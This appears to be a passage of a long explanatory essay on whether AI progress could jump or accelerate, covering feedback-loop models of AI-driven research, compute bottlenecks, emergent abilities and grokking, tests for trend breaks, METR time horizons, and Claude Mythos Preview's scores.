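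### How strong the feedback loop is now

In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, with seven other economists, introduced a model built around quantities that AI companies could measure. They use it to examine whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or hardware. Their note, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (METR, 2026), avoids using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any such feedback, and others only to fully autonomous development.

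The loop has three links, whose strengths multiply. More research effort makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. In the September version of the paper, Cunningham and colleagues set the strength of the first link at 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. Based on past data, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

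Progress would accelerate if those 4.5 points at least doubled research effort, which requires a gain of roughly 15% per point. The paper uses a rough calculation for this third link because almost no direct evidence was available. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. After a further 16 points of progress, Anthropic engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread evenly, that is 9% per point, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be for progress to accelerate.

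The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it is the engineers' own estimate and labour is only one input to research. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the average would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably growing, and METR's note does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

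In the same model, progress can also speed up only briefly. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that cost the same, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce its cost to almost nothing, the total cost only halves. AI may also improve faster mainly at work that is easy to check, such as optimising code, while its broader abilities improve at the old rate. A forecast of a sudden jump in general capability would then be wrong even if software became much more efficient.

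### Whether the loop is too weak

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop of AI speeding up its own development would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving much faster than nearly any other technology, but sees no sign of runaway acceleration. He argues that ideas become harder to find, that progress at the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace.

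Naam's chart, which refers to Cunningham and colleagues' model, shows the loop as five to ten times too weak, but their own rough calculation leaves it short by a factor of less than two. If they are right about the other two links, Naam's figure would mean that 16 points of progress had multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6. That is plausible if engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them, or if faster coding adds little to research as a whole.

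The best reply to Naam's argument is that the loop may be getting stronger. If its strength doubled every year, a tenfold shortfall would disappear in a little over three years. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. His case is stronger against an explosion already under way than against one several years from now.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. It argues that as a company devotes more agents and computing power to a problem, the agents repeat more of each other's work. Estimates of *r* from past research already account for duplicated work among people, because it lowers measured progress. But copies of a single AI model may duplicate more work than people do, because they are likely to have the same ideas.

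### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model has another large gap, which the paper acknowledges. It includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If AI researchers have to wait for experiments, adding more researchers may achieve little.

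In Tadepalli's data, counting experiment computing as a research input raises the growth of inputs from 0.86 to 1.15 a year, which lowers efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. Computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending in that calculation. If software progress multiplied only the AI researchers, who make up the other third, the feedback would have about a quarter of the strength it needs. If it also made experiments cheaper at the same rate, as Eth and Davidson think possible, the returns would stay at 0.80, which on these numbers would remove most of the shortfall but not all of it.

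The direct evidence is contradictory. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers. They found that replacement was easy when they counted all research computing, but almost impossible when they counted only experiments as large as the leading models. If the first result is right, a large AI workforce could make up for scarce chips, but if the second is right, most of that workforce would be idle.

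Computing power for training could also be a bottleneck. One analysis attributes a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 mostly to changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run; without them, the gain is only 2.6-fold. If future improvements also need ever larger training runs, progress will stall when hardware stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept building larger ones, and had little reason to look for anything else. Fixed hardware would give them a reason to look for other methods, but nobody knows how much they would find.

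Experiments inside AI companies could settle part of this dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling only the researchers added almost no progress, a forecaster should greatly lower the probability of a software intelligence explosion.

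### Physical experiments

Some discoveries require tests in the physical world, which intelligence may do little to speed up. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models a researcher who picks the best available idea with some probability and otherwise picks at random. In the model, every test takes the same time, whoever chooses it.

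Suppose 10% of the ideas are good. A researcher who picks the best idea 90% of the time, and otherwise guesses at random, tests a good one 91% of the time. One who picks the best idea 10% of the time tests a good one 19% of the time, so the first researcher progresses 4.8 times as fast. The advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but it can't exceed ninefold (90/10). In Luuk's simulations, the advantage between these two levels of intelligence ranged from 1.8-fold to 8.9-fold. A researcher who always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to make every discovery when tests were slow, and 9.4 when each test was a hundred times faster.

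Luuk concedes that purely digital work allows much faster trial and error, and most research on AI software is digital. The argument therefore casts more doubt on a superintelligent AI quickly inventing new biotechnology than on AI quickly improving its own software. Luuk's ceiling also depends on the assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of idea, but a better researcher might also design a quicker test or learn more from each result. Still, even a brilliant AI researcher would have to wait for a long training run to finish, much as it would for a slow physical test.

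### What a figure of 49% means

The 49% is the share of randomly drawn inputs that satisfy two conditions in one model, and Tadepalli states that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The draws reflect uncertainty about the inputs, but not about whether the model is right. For example, no draw allows for a shortage of experiments. The model also leaves out full automation of research, which some experts expect within a few years, and treats AI with better research judgement than any human as no more than a gain in efficiency.

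The share also counts any *r* above 1 as an explosion, no matter how far above 1 it is. With an *r* of 1.07 and a first doubling that takes a year, the arithmetic behind the earlier table gives about 13 doublings in a decade instead of 10, which would put software only three years ahead of its old trend. An *r* of 2 would produce far faster growth.

Efficiency rises continuously in these models, so even a dramatic explosion would be an acceleration, not a discontinuity. With an *r* of 2, efficiency goes through one doubling in the first year, about 1.5 doublings in the second and about 3.5 in the third. The curve becomes vertical in the fourth year, so someone who checked only once a year could record a discontinuity of more than ten years, unless software had reached a limit first.

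A forecaster therefore has to make several judgements to get from 49% to a probability of a discontinuity. In the following example, every input except the 49% is invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance that experiments are no serious obstacle, and that the chance of a software intelligence explosion is 49% in that case and 5% otherwise. The overall chance of an explosion is then 27%. If one explosion in five would include a single advance worth ten years of past progress, this route adds only about 5 percentage points to the probability of a discontinuity. Most of that increase would apply to the period after AI had taken over AI research.

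## Experiments on sudden gains in neural networks

An AI system could also gain an ability suddenly during ordinary training, even if AI does none of the research. Developers improve neural networks largely by making them bigger and training them longer on more data, all of which they can do gradually. If gradual increases can make an ability appear abruptly, a company could produce a jump without planning one. Researchers can test whether gradual increases have this effect by training hundreds of small networks under controlled conditions, whereas nobody can run comparable experiments with ships or explosives.

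Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Their loss, which measures how badly they predict it, usually falls smoothly as they grow. Researchers disagree about whether their abilities improve as smoothly.

### Abilities that appear at a certain size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from small models. They listed dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected a design flaw, but a later model of the same general type beat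 chance with 540 billion parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If each step succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the model completes the whole task 0.8^20 of the time, or about 1%. If each step succeeds with probability 0.98, it completes the task about 67% of the time. Researchers who count only finished tasks therefore see a useless system become a useful one when the error rate per step falls from 20% to 2%.

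Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The share of fully correct answers rose sharply with size, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. With a larger set of problems, even the smallest models got more answers right than expected by chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also made image-processing networks seem to gain an ability suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

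Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six emergent tasks, they found that loss improved with model size while the usual scores stayed near chance. They argued that the lack of partial credit for long answers could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions. But multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too. A model that raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 30% still gets no credit if it assigns 31% to a wrong option. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers using the probability it assigned to each option, its jumps disappeared.

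People drew opposite conclusions about AGI from the two papers. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, presented the first paper as strong evidence that language models often make surprising jumps, but not as settling the debate about hard takeoff. Stanford University's article about the second paper was titled *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* and included the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

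That heading goes too far, because a customer who needs all 20 steps done correctly does see an abrupt gain. Its speed depends on how fast the error rate per step falls. If that rate starts at 20% and halves every year (an invented rate), the share of finished tasks goes from 1% to 12%, 36% and 60% in successive years. A forecaster could have predicted the whole series by tracking the steps, but would be surprised if they tracked only finished tasks.

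### What builds up during grokking

Abilities can also appear late in the training of a single network. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on half of all possible division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered those problems almost perfectly. It showed very little sign of solving the other half until about step 100,000, and came close to a perfect score on them only near step 1,000,000. The researchers named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

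Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined what happens inside a network during the delay. They trained a network to add two numbers in a system that wraps around at 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that the trained network turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating around a circle, using five frequencies. They then removed parts of the network's output at earlier stages of training. They kept only those five frequencies to measure how well the rotation method worked alone, and removed only those five to measure how much the network still relied on memorised answers.

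The network spent the first 1,400 passes through its data memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the rotation method, but its score on unseen problems barely moved. That score rose sharply only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as training removed the memorised answers. Weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the network's parameters, drove this removal because it favours the method that works with smaller parameters. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the network never grokked.

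A sudden change in behaviour can therefore follow a long, gradual change inside the network. This gives a forecaster only limited warning, because Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished method before they could see it forming. They also could not predict when the score would jump. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI, researchers still typically derive measures of this gradual change from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages.

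Grokking also depends heavily on the conditions of training. When Power and colleagues trained a network on only 25% to 30% of the problems in another task, removing one more percentage point lengthened the typical delay by 40% to 50%. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, enough data removed the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in the arithmetic tasks where it had first appeared. Grokking shows that a hidden change can become visible late, but it is not a general rule about how networks learn.

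### Random differences between training runs

Most charts of ability against size show one network per size, because training is expensive. But networks with the same design and data can differ in ability, since training starts from random values. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 networks at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

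Suppose, as a made-up example, that a small network has a 20% chance of success, a medium one 50% and a large one 80%. A researcher who trains one of each has a 32% chance of seeing the small and medium networks fail and the large one succeed, which looks like a threshold at the largest size. Another researcher who trains the same designs may not see this pattern.

These results count against both sides of the earlier dispute. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain them. But some networks succeeded at sizes well below the size at which most did. The experiments did reveal one real threshold, at a depth of three layers, where successful networks first appeared abruptly.

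The same researchers then studied Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They made 80 copies of a version with half a billion parameters, reset the final layers of each to random values, and retrained the copies on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, some still scored close to zero, while the rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all copies scored around the guessing level or better. The copies near zero had not learned to answer in the required format, so a jump on a well-known exam can mean only that a model has learned how to take the exam.

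In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training. They used Pythia, a set of language models with public snapshots from throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, but some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared at a different point in each run, and earlier on average in larger models. Late in training, the snapshots are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so a change between consecutive snapshots takes at most 0.7% of the run.

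These jumps coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 components from the snapshot just after a jump into the snapshot just before it. The earlier snapshot could then do most of what the later one could, so the bottleneck had been learning which earlier tokens to attend to.

A company that trains only one very large model cannot tell whether the model crossed a threshold or the training run was lucky. Luck should matter less for the best model in the industry. If ten companies each had an independent 50% chance of obtaining an ability, the chance that all ten would fail would be about 0.1%. Their results are probably not independent, since they use similar methods, but bad luck alone is unlikely to delay a whole field's progress for ten years and then let it happen all at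 once.

### Whether researchers can predict an ability

Some of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent were predictable. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) covers four of them, all BIG-Bench tasks. When the researchers plotted more models, performance on these tasks followed smooth S-shaped curves, and they could predict it accurately using only models that still did badly.

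Four tasks are a small sample, and a wider survey was less encouraging. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance got worse, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or improved in a breakthrough. Most of these patterns are not jumps, so the other 61% shows how often performance was unpredictable rather than how often it jumped. The pattern also varied with experimental details. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting task performance as a challenge, even with carefully chosen scores.

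Researchers have had more success predicting when models gain one ability whose mechanism they understand. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) models the number of training updates before induction heads form as e^α*B*^β*C*^γ, where *B* is the number of texts per update and *C* is the length of each text. The fitted exponents are β = −0.47 and γ = −0.59, so doubling the number of texts cuts the updates needed by about 28%, and doubling their length cuts them by about 34%. The formula accounts for about 97% of the variation between settings.

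It gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so it cannot predict the random differences between them. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicted these differences by tracking an earlier component that induction heads need, one that attends to the previous token. In 30 small networks with identical settings, the ability to copy repeated text appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The order in which the networks formed the earlier component closely matched the order in which they gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977). The component gave a typical warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the run. Falling loss matched the order just as well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

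Howe then fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tried it on new networks. It predicted when the ability would appear to within 150 steps in 10 out of 10 runs of a wider network, and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. It gave no false alarms in six control runs where the networks could not learn the ability. But in a language designed to make the earlier component useful for another purpose, it gave a false alarm in all 10 control runs. A rule that also required early signs of the behaviour gave no false alarms there. Halving the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the network, made the warning period 2.27 times as long.

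These forecasts work for a named ability with a known precursor. They don't help with abilities that nobody has thought of or whose parts nobody has identified, which matter most for a surprise on the way to AGI. Howe's networks were also tiny, with only two layers in the main experiment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, states that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are, and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. The report's example is adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. That jump came from a new way of using the models, so a forecast based on size alone would miss it.

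### From single tasks to overall ability

A sudden jump in general capability would have to show up in an average over many tasks, and averaging can hide even very sharp changes on individual tasks. The table extends the earlier example to tasks of three lengths, again assuming that a model must get every step right.

| Chance that each step succeeds | 5-step task | 20-step task | 100-step task | Average |
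|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0% | 24% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 1% | 38% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% | 57% |

The short task improves first and the 20-step task last, so the average score rises more evenly than the score on the 20-step task. If every task had 20 steps, averaging would not make the rise any smoother.

A language model's total loss can decline smoothly even though its loss on individual tokens drops suddenly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters in more than 110 runs, on up to 300 billion tokens. They recorded how well the models predicted each token in a fixed set of texts during training. The loss on a single token typically stayed level, dropped over a short interval and then levelled off again. The drop came early in training for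 many tokens and later for progressively fewer. The researchers could reproduce the smooth decline in total loss by combining the timing of the drops with one typical shape for them all. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, likewise argue that breakthroughs are frequent in training but that the overall loss obscures them.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes a theoretical model in which a network's loss is the sum of its losses on many separate skills, or "quanta", so its overall loss can fall smoothly even when it gains individual abilities abruptly.

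Jumps in single tasks are weak evidence that overall ability will jump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers would see such jumps 99% of the time if a jump in overall ability were coming and 95% of the time if it were not. Seeing them would raise a 10% probability of an overall jump to only 10.4%.

Suppose AI masters 100 tasks, each in a single leap, at random times over 20 years. Its average score across these tasks rises by about 5 points a year. The chance that it masters ten or more tasks in any given year is only about 3%, and exactly ten would put the average just one year ahead of its trend. If progress became twice as fast, AI would master about ten tasks every year. People would then see twice as many sudden gains, as they may have done in 2026, but the average would show an acceleration rather than a discontinuity.

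The calculation changes if one ability makes many others possible. If 50 of the 100 tasks all needed the same missing skill and nothing else, gaining it would raise the average by 50 points at once. That is ten years of progress at the old rate, which meets AI Impacts' definition of a substantial discontinuity. Yudkowsky expects this situation when he argues that general intelligence has a missing ingredient.

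The experiments contain a few small examples of unlocking. Induction heads need the component that attends to the previous token, and a model needs both to continue a repeated sequence. The MMLU exam looks like a larger example. Wei and colleagues found that models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on average across its subjects, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. They found this striking because the exam covers so many fields. But Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests that the requirement shared by all the subjects may have been the ability to use the answer format. If so, the average jumped when models became able to show knowledge they had been acquiring gradually.

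Step-by-step reasoning is a stronger candidate because it can help with any problem that has several parts. Wei and colleagues reported that prompting for step-by-step reasoning beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. But in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most evidence on newer reasoning techniques came from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagreed about whether the gains would extend to other fields.

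A skill that many tasks require would cause the largest jump if models gained it last, when they already had everything else the tasks required, just as range was the last thing aeroplanes needed to cross the Atlantic. But developers who saw many tasks fail for the same reason would have a strong incentive to work on the missing skill before the others were complete.

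## Measured trends in frontier AI since 2024

If AI models gained a skill that many tasks require, their average scores would jump. Companies have released enough models since 2023 for researchers to check whether such a jump, or a lasting change in the pace of progress, has happened.

### How to test for a break in a trend

The simplest test fits the same record with a single straight line and with a line that bends at one date, the breakpoint. The bent line always fits at least as well because it has more adjustable quantities, so the tester needs a rule for when the better fit justifies them. A common rule is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which here equals *n* ln(*E*/*n*) + *k* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of data points, *E* is the sum of the squared errors and *k* is the number of quantities the tester has to estimate. The tester chooses the line with the lower BIC.

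Suppose the record has 20 models and a single line leaves a squared error of 40. The line has two fitted quantities, a starting level and a slope, so its BIC is 19.9. The bent line has four, because it adds a second slope and a breakpoint. If it cuts the error to 25, its BIC is 16.4, and it is the better choice because its BIC is lower. If it cuts the error only to 32, its BIC is 21.4 and the single line is the better choice. With 20 models, a bend has to remove about a quarter of the single line's error to give a lower BIC.

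An acceleration appears as a bend in a trend and a discontinuity as a step, but the two are hard to tell apart when the break is recent. For example, if yearly records are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 50, a second line starting at the fourth record has a slope of 20 a year, twice the old pace. If it starts at the third, the slope is 15. The data also fit a step of 10 points, or one year of progress, with no change of pace. A record of 60 the next year would favour the step, and one of 70 would favour the doubled pace.

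A curve that fits the past may still forecast badly, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) judges eight curves by their predictions, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models, measured its error on the models of the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. It also checked whether leaving out any single model would change which curve predicted best, and it prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

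### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

No single benchmark is useful for long, because models soon score close to the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates examinees' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

In a mathematics index that Epoch AI built to be comparable with the ECI, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))), where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. If *a* is 1, it is 73% when ability exceeds difficulty by one unit and 88% when it exceeds difficulty by two. Two models that took different tests can still be compared if other models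 took both tests. The ECI is scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

A point on this scale has no natural meaning outside the tests, so a ten-point gain might matter little at one level and transform an industry at another. The index also depends on which benchmarks exist. Many test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models directly on similar work. The ECI has no score for Claude Mythos Preview.

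### The break of September 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In an analysis of scores up to the end of August 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved at a nearly constant rate of 14 points a year, while the best models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year.

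Scores jumped as well as starting to rise faster. The trend line for reasoning models starts about 4.7 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. AI Impacts' method gives a similar result for individual models. When o1-mini came out, it scored 6.6 points more than the previous best model. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken just over a year, but it came in twelve weeks, a discontinuity of about ten months. Its successor, o1, gained another 6 points three months later, a discontinuity of about eight months. Under AI Impacts' rule, two such gains in a row made the faster pace the new trend at the end of 2024.

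Since then, no record-setting model has been more than 1.7 points, or six weeks of progress, above the new line. In June 2026, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next such model extended about 5 points above the line. A model four months ahead of the line would therefore have been unusual, and a ten-year jump would have been nearly thirty times as large.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of a 2024 acceleration in the ECI, the mathematics index and METR's time horizons, but none in an index based on WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 is a set of machine-learning problems on which models have only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not aimed their recent training at such conditions, which may explain the difference. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI's analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

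Several things changed at once in late 2024, so the cause of the acceleration is hard to identify. Companies made more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check, and gave models more computing power to answer each question. These methods work best on tasks where success is easy to check, and the three measures that accelerated mostly cover such tasks. A forecaster can therefore be more confident of an acceleration in coding and mathematics than of one across all abilities. Epoch AI also could not determine the new growth rate precisely, because several steadily steepening curves forecast almost as well as the two straight lines.

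### Time horizons and their limits

The other widely used trend is METR's time horizon, the time a human needs for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. On these figures, the doubling time was about six months before o1 and just under four months afterwards.

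People often misread the measure. METR (2026) explains that a four-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for four hours, since the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The measure is also imprecise.

The estimates quickly became less precise in 2026. In January Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. But Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the collection, few of the tasks were very long, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for the very long ones instead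 of timing them.

An interval that wide makes a jump very hard to detect. At the rate since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, a rise from 5 to 12 hours would take about five and a half months. It took two and a half months, so the model was about three months ahead of the trend. The low end of the interval would put it two months behind the trend, and the high end more than a year ahead.

The choice of curve matters even more for forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several curves to METR's results, including one that rises steadily, one that accelerates and one that levels off. Their forecasts differ greatly, but the data give little reason to prefer one curve, so the forecast depends largely on the forecaster's prior.

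METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

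The horizons also seem to be much shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratio is also growing, since OpenAI's horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. A constant ratio would not change the measured doubling time, but if the ratio keeps growing, part of the acceleration in benchmark scores will turn out to reflect faster improvement on tests than in ordinary work.

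### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the most plausible recent candidate for a jump. By spring 2026, Anthropic's models had been gaining 13.6 points a year on the AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, equal to about five months of progress. On Epoch AI's index of hacking skill, it was about seven months ahead of trend.

The AECI result could also mean that the trend had become steeper. Anthropic compared the slope after a breakpoint with the slope before it, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on the breakpoint. A range that wide is typical when a short record ends with one very high score, because that score determines almost all of the later slope if the breakpoint is late. Every breakpoint gave a ratio well above 1, so something had changed, but the ratio alone could not show whether it was a faster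 trend or a single step.

Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out the same month and returned close to the earlier trend line. On Epoch AI's public index, it scored only one point higher than the Opus model released ten weeks earlier and 4 points below the industry trend.

The lead could be due to chance. If the AECI scatters about its trend as much as the ECI does, a lead of 5.8 points is slightly above the top of the 90% interval. Each model has a one in twenty chance of landing above that interval, so there is about an even chance that at least one of thirteen record-setting models would. Chance is a less plausible explanation if other measures agree. The hacking index does, but it covers a narrow set of skills on which Anthropic's new model was especially strong.

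Size is a more convincing explanation. Mythos Preview reportedly belongs to a new tier of models that is larger than Anthropic's Opus tier. Building a larger model moves a company ahead of its own trend once, and its later models fall back towards that trend unless model size also keeps growing faster than before. Opus 4.7 fits this account well. But a weaker result from a smaller model doesn't rule out a jump, because Mythos Preview was still the best model available. It shows only that the gain did not immediately carry over to cheaper models.

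A jump for the whole industry is more doubtful. In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. It scored 162.5 on the ECI, the highest in Epoch AI's data, but only half a point above the industry's trend. That trend was fitted partly to Fable 5's own score, but fitting it without that score still puts the model only 0.7 points, or two and a half weeks, ahead. If Mythos Preview had been exactly as good as Fable 5, it would have been about two and a half months ahead of the industry in April. The 5.8 points therefore probably reflect Anthropic catching up with or overtaking its competitors more than a jump in what AI could do.

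Later scores can help decide between the explanations because each implies a different gap from the old line. If Mythos Preview was a fluke, Anthropic's models should soon be back on that line. If scores jumped once and the pace didn't change, the models should stay about 5.8 points above it. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate, they should be about 12 points above it after a year and keep pulling away.

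Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models now support a change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that public models alone can support a case for a step at Mythos and no other change. He argues that the internal models rule this out, and that including the newest of them raises the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

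A step and a change of pace can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the AECI graph without its trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data points quite well. On this reading, part of the 1.9-fold acceleration is a one-off step. The graph has too few data points to show how much, but a step of a few AECI points still equals months of progress.

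### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The estimate of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether progress at Anthropic had sped up and how much of any increase was due to AI, and it had unusually deep access to the company's data for an outside group. Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited the researchers shortly before its planned stock market debut. METR takes no payment for such work but accepts access and free use of models.

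According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic cancelled one planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

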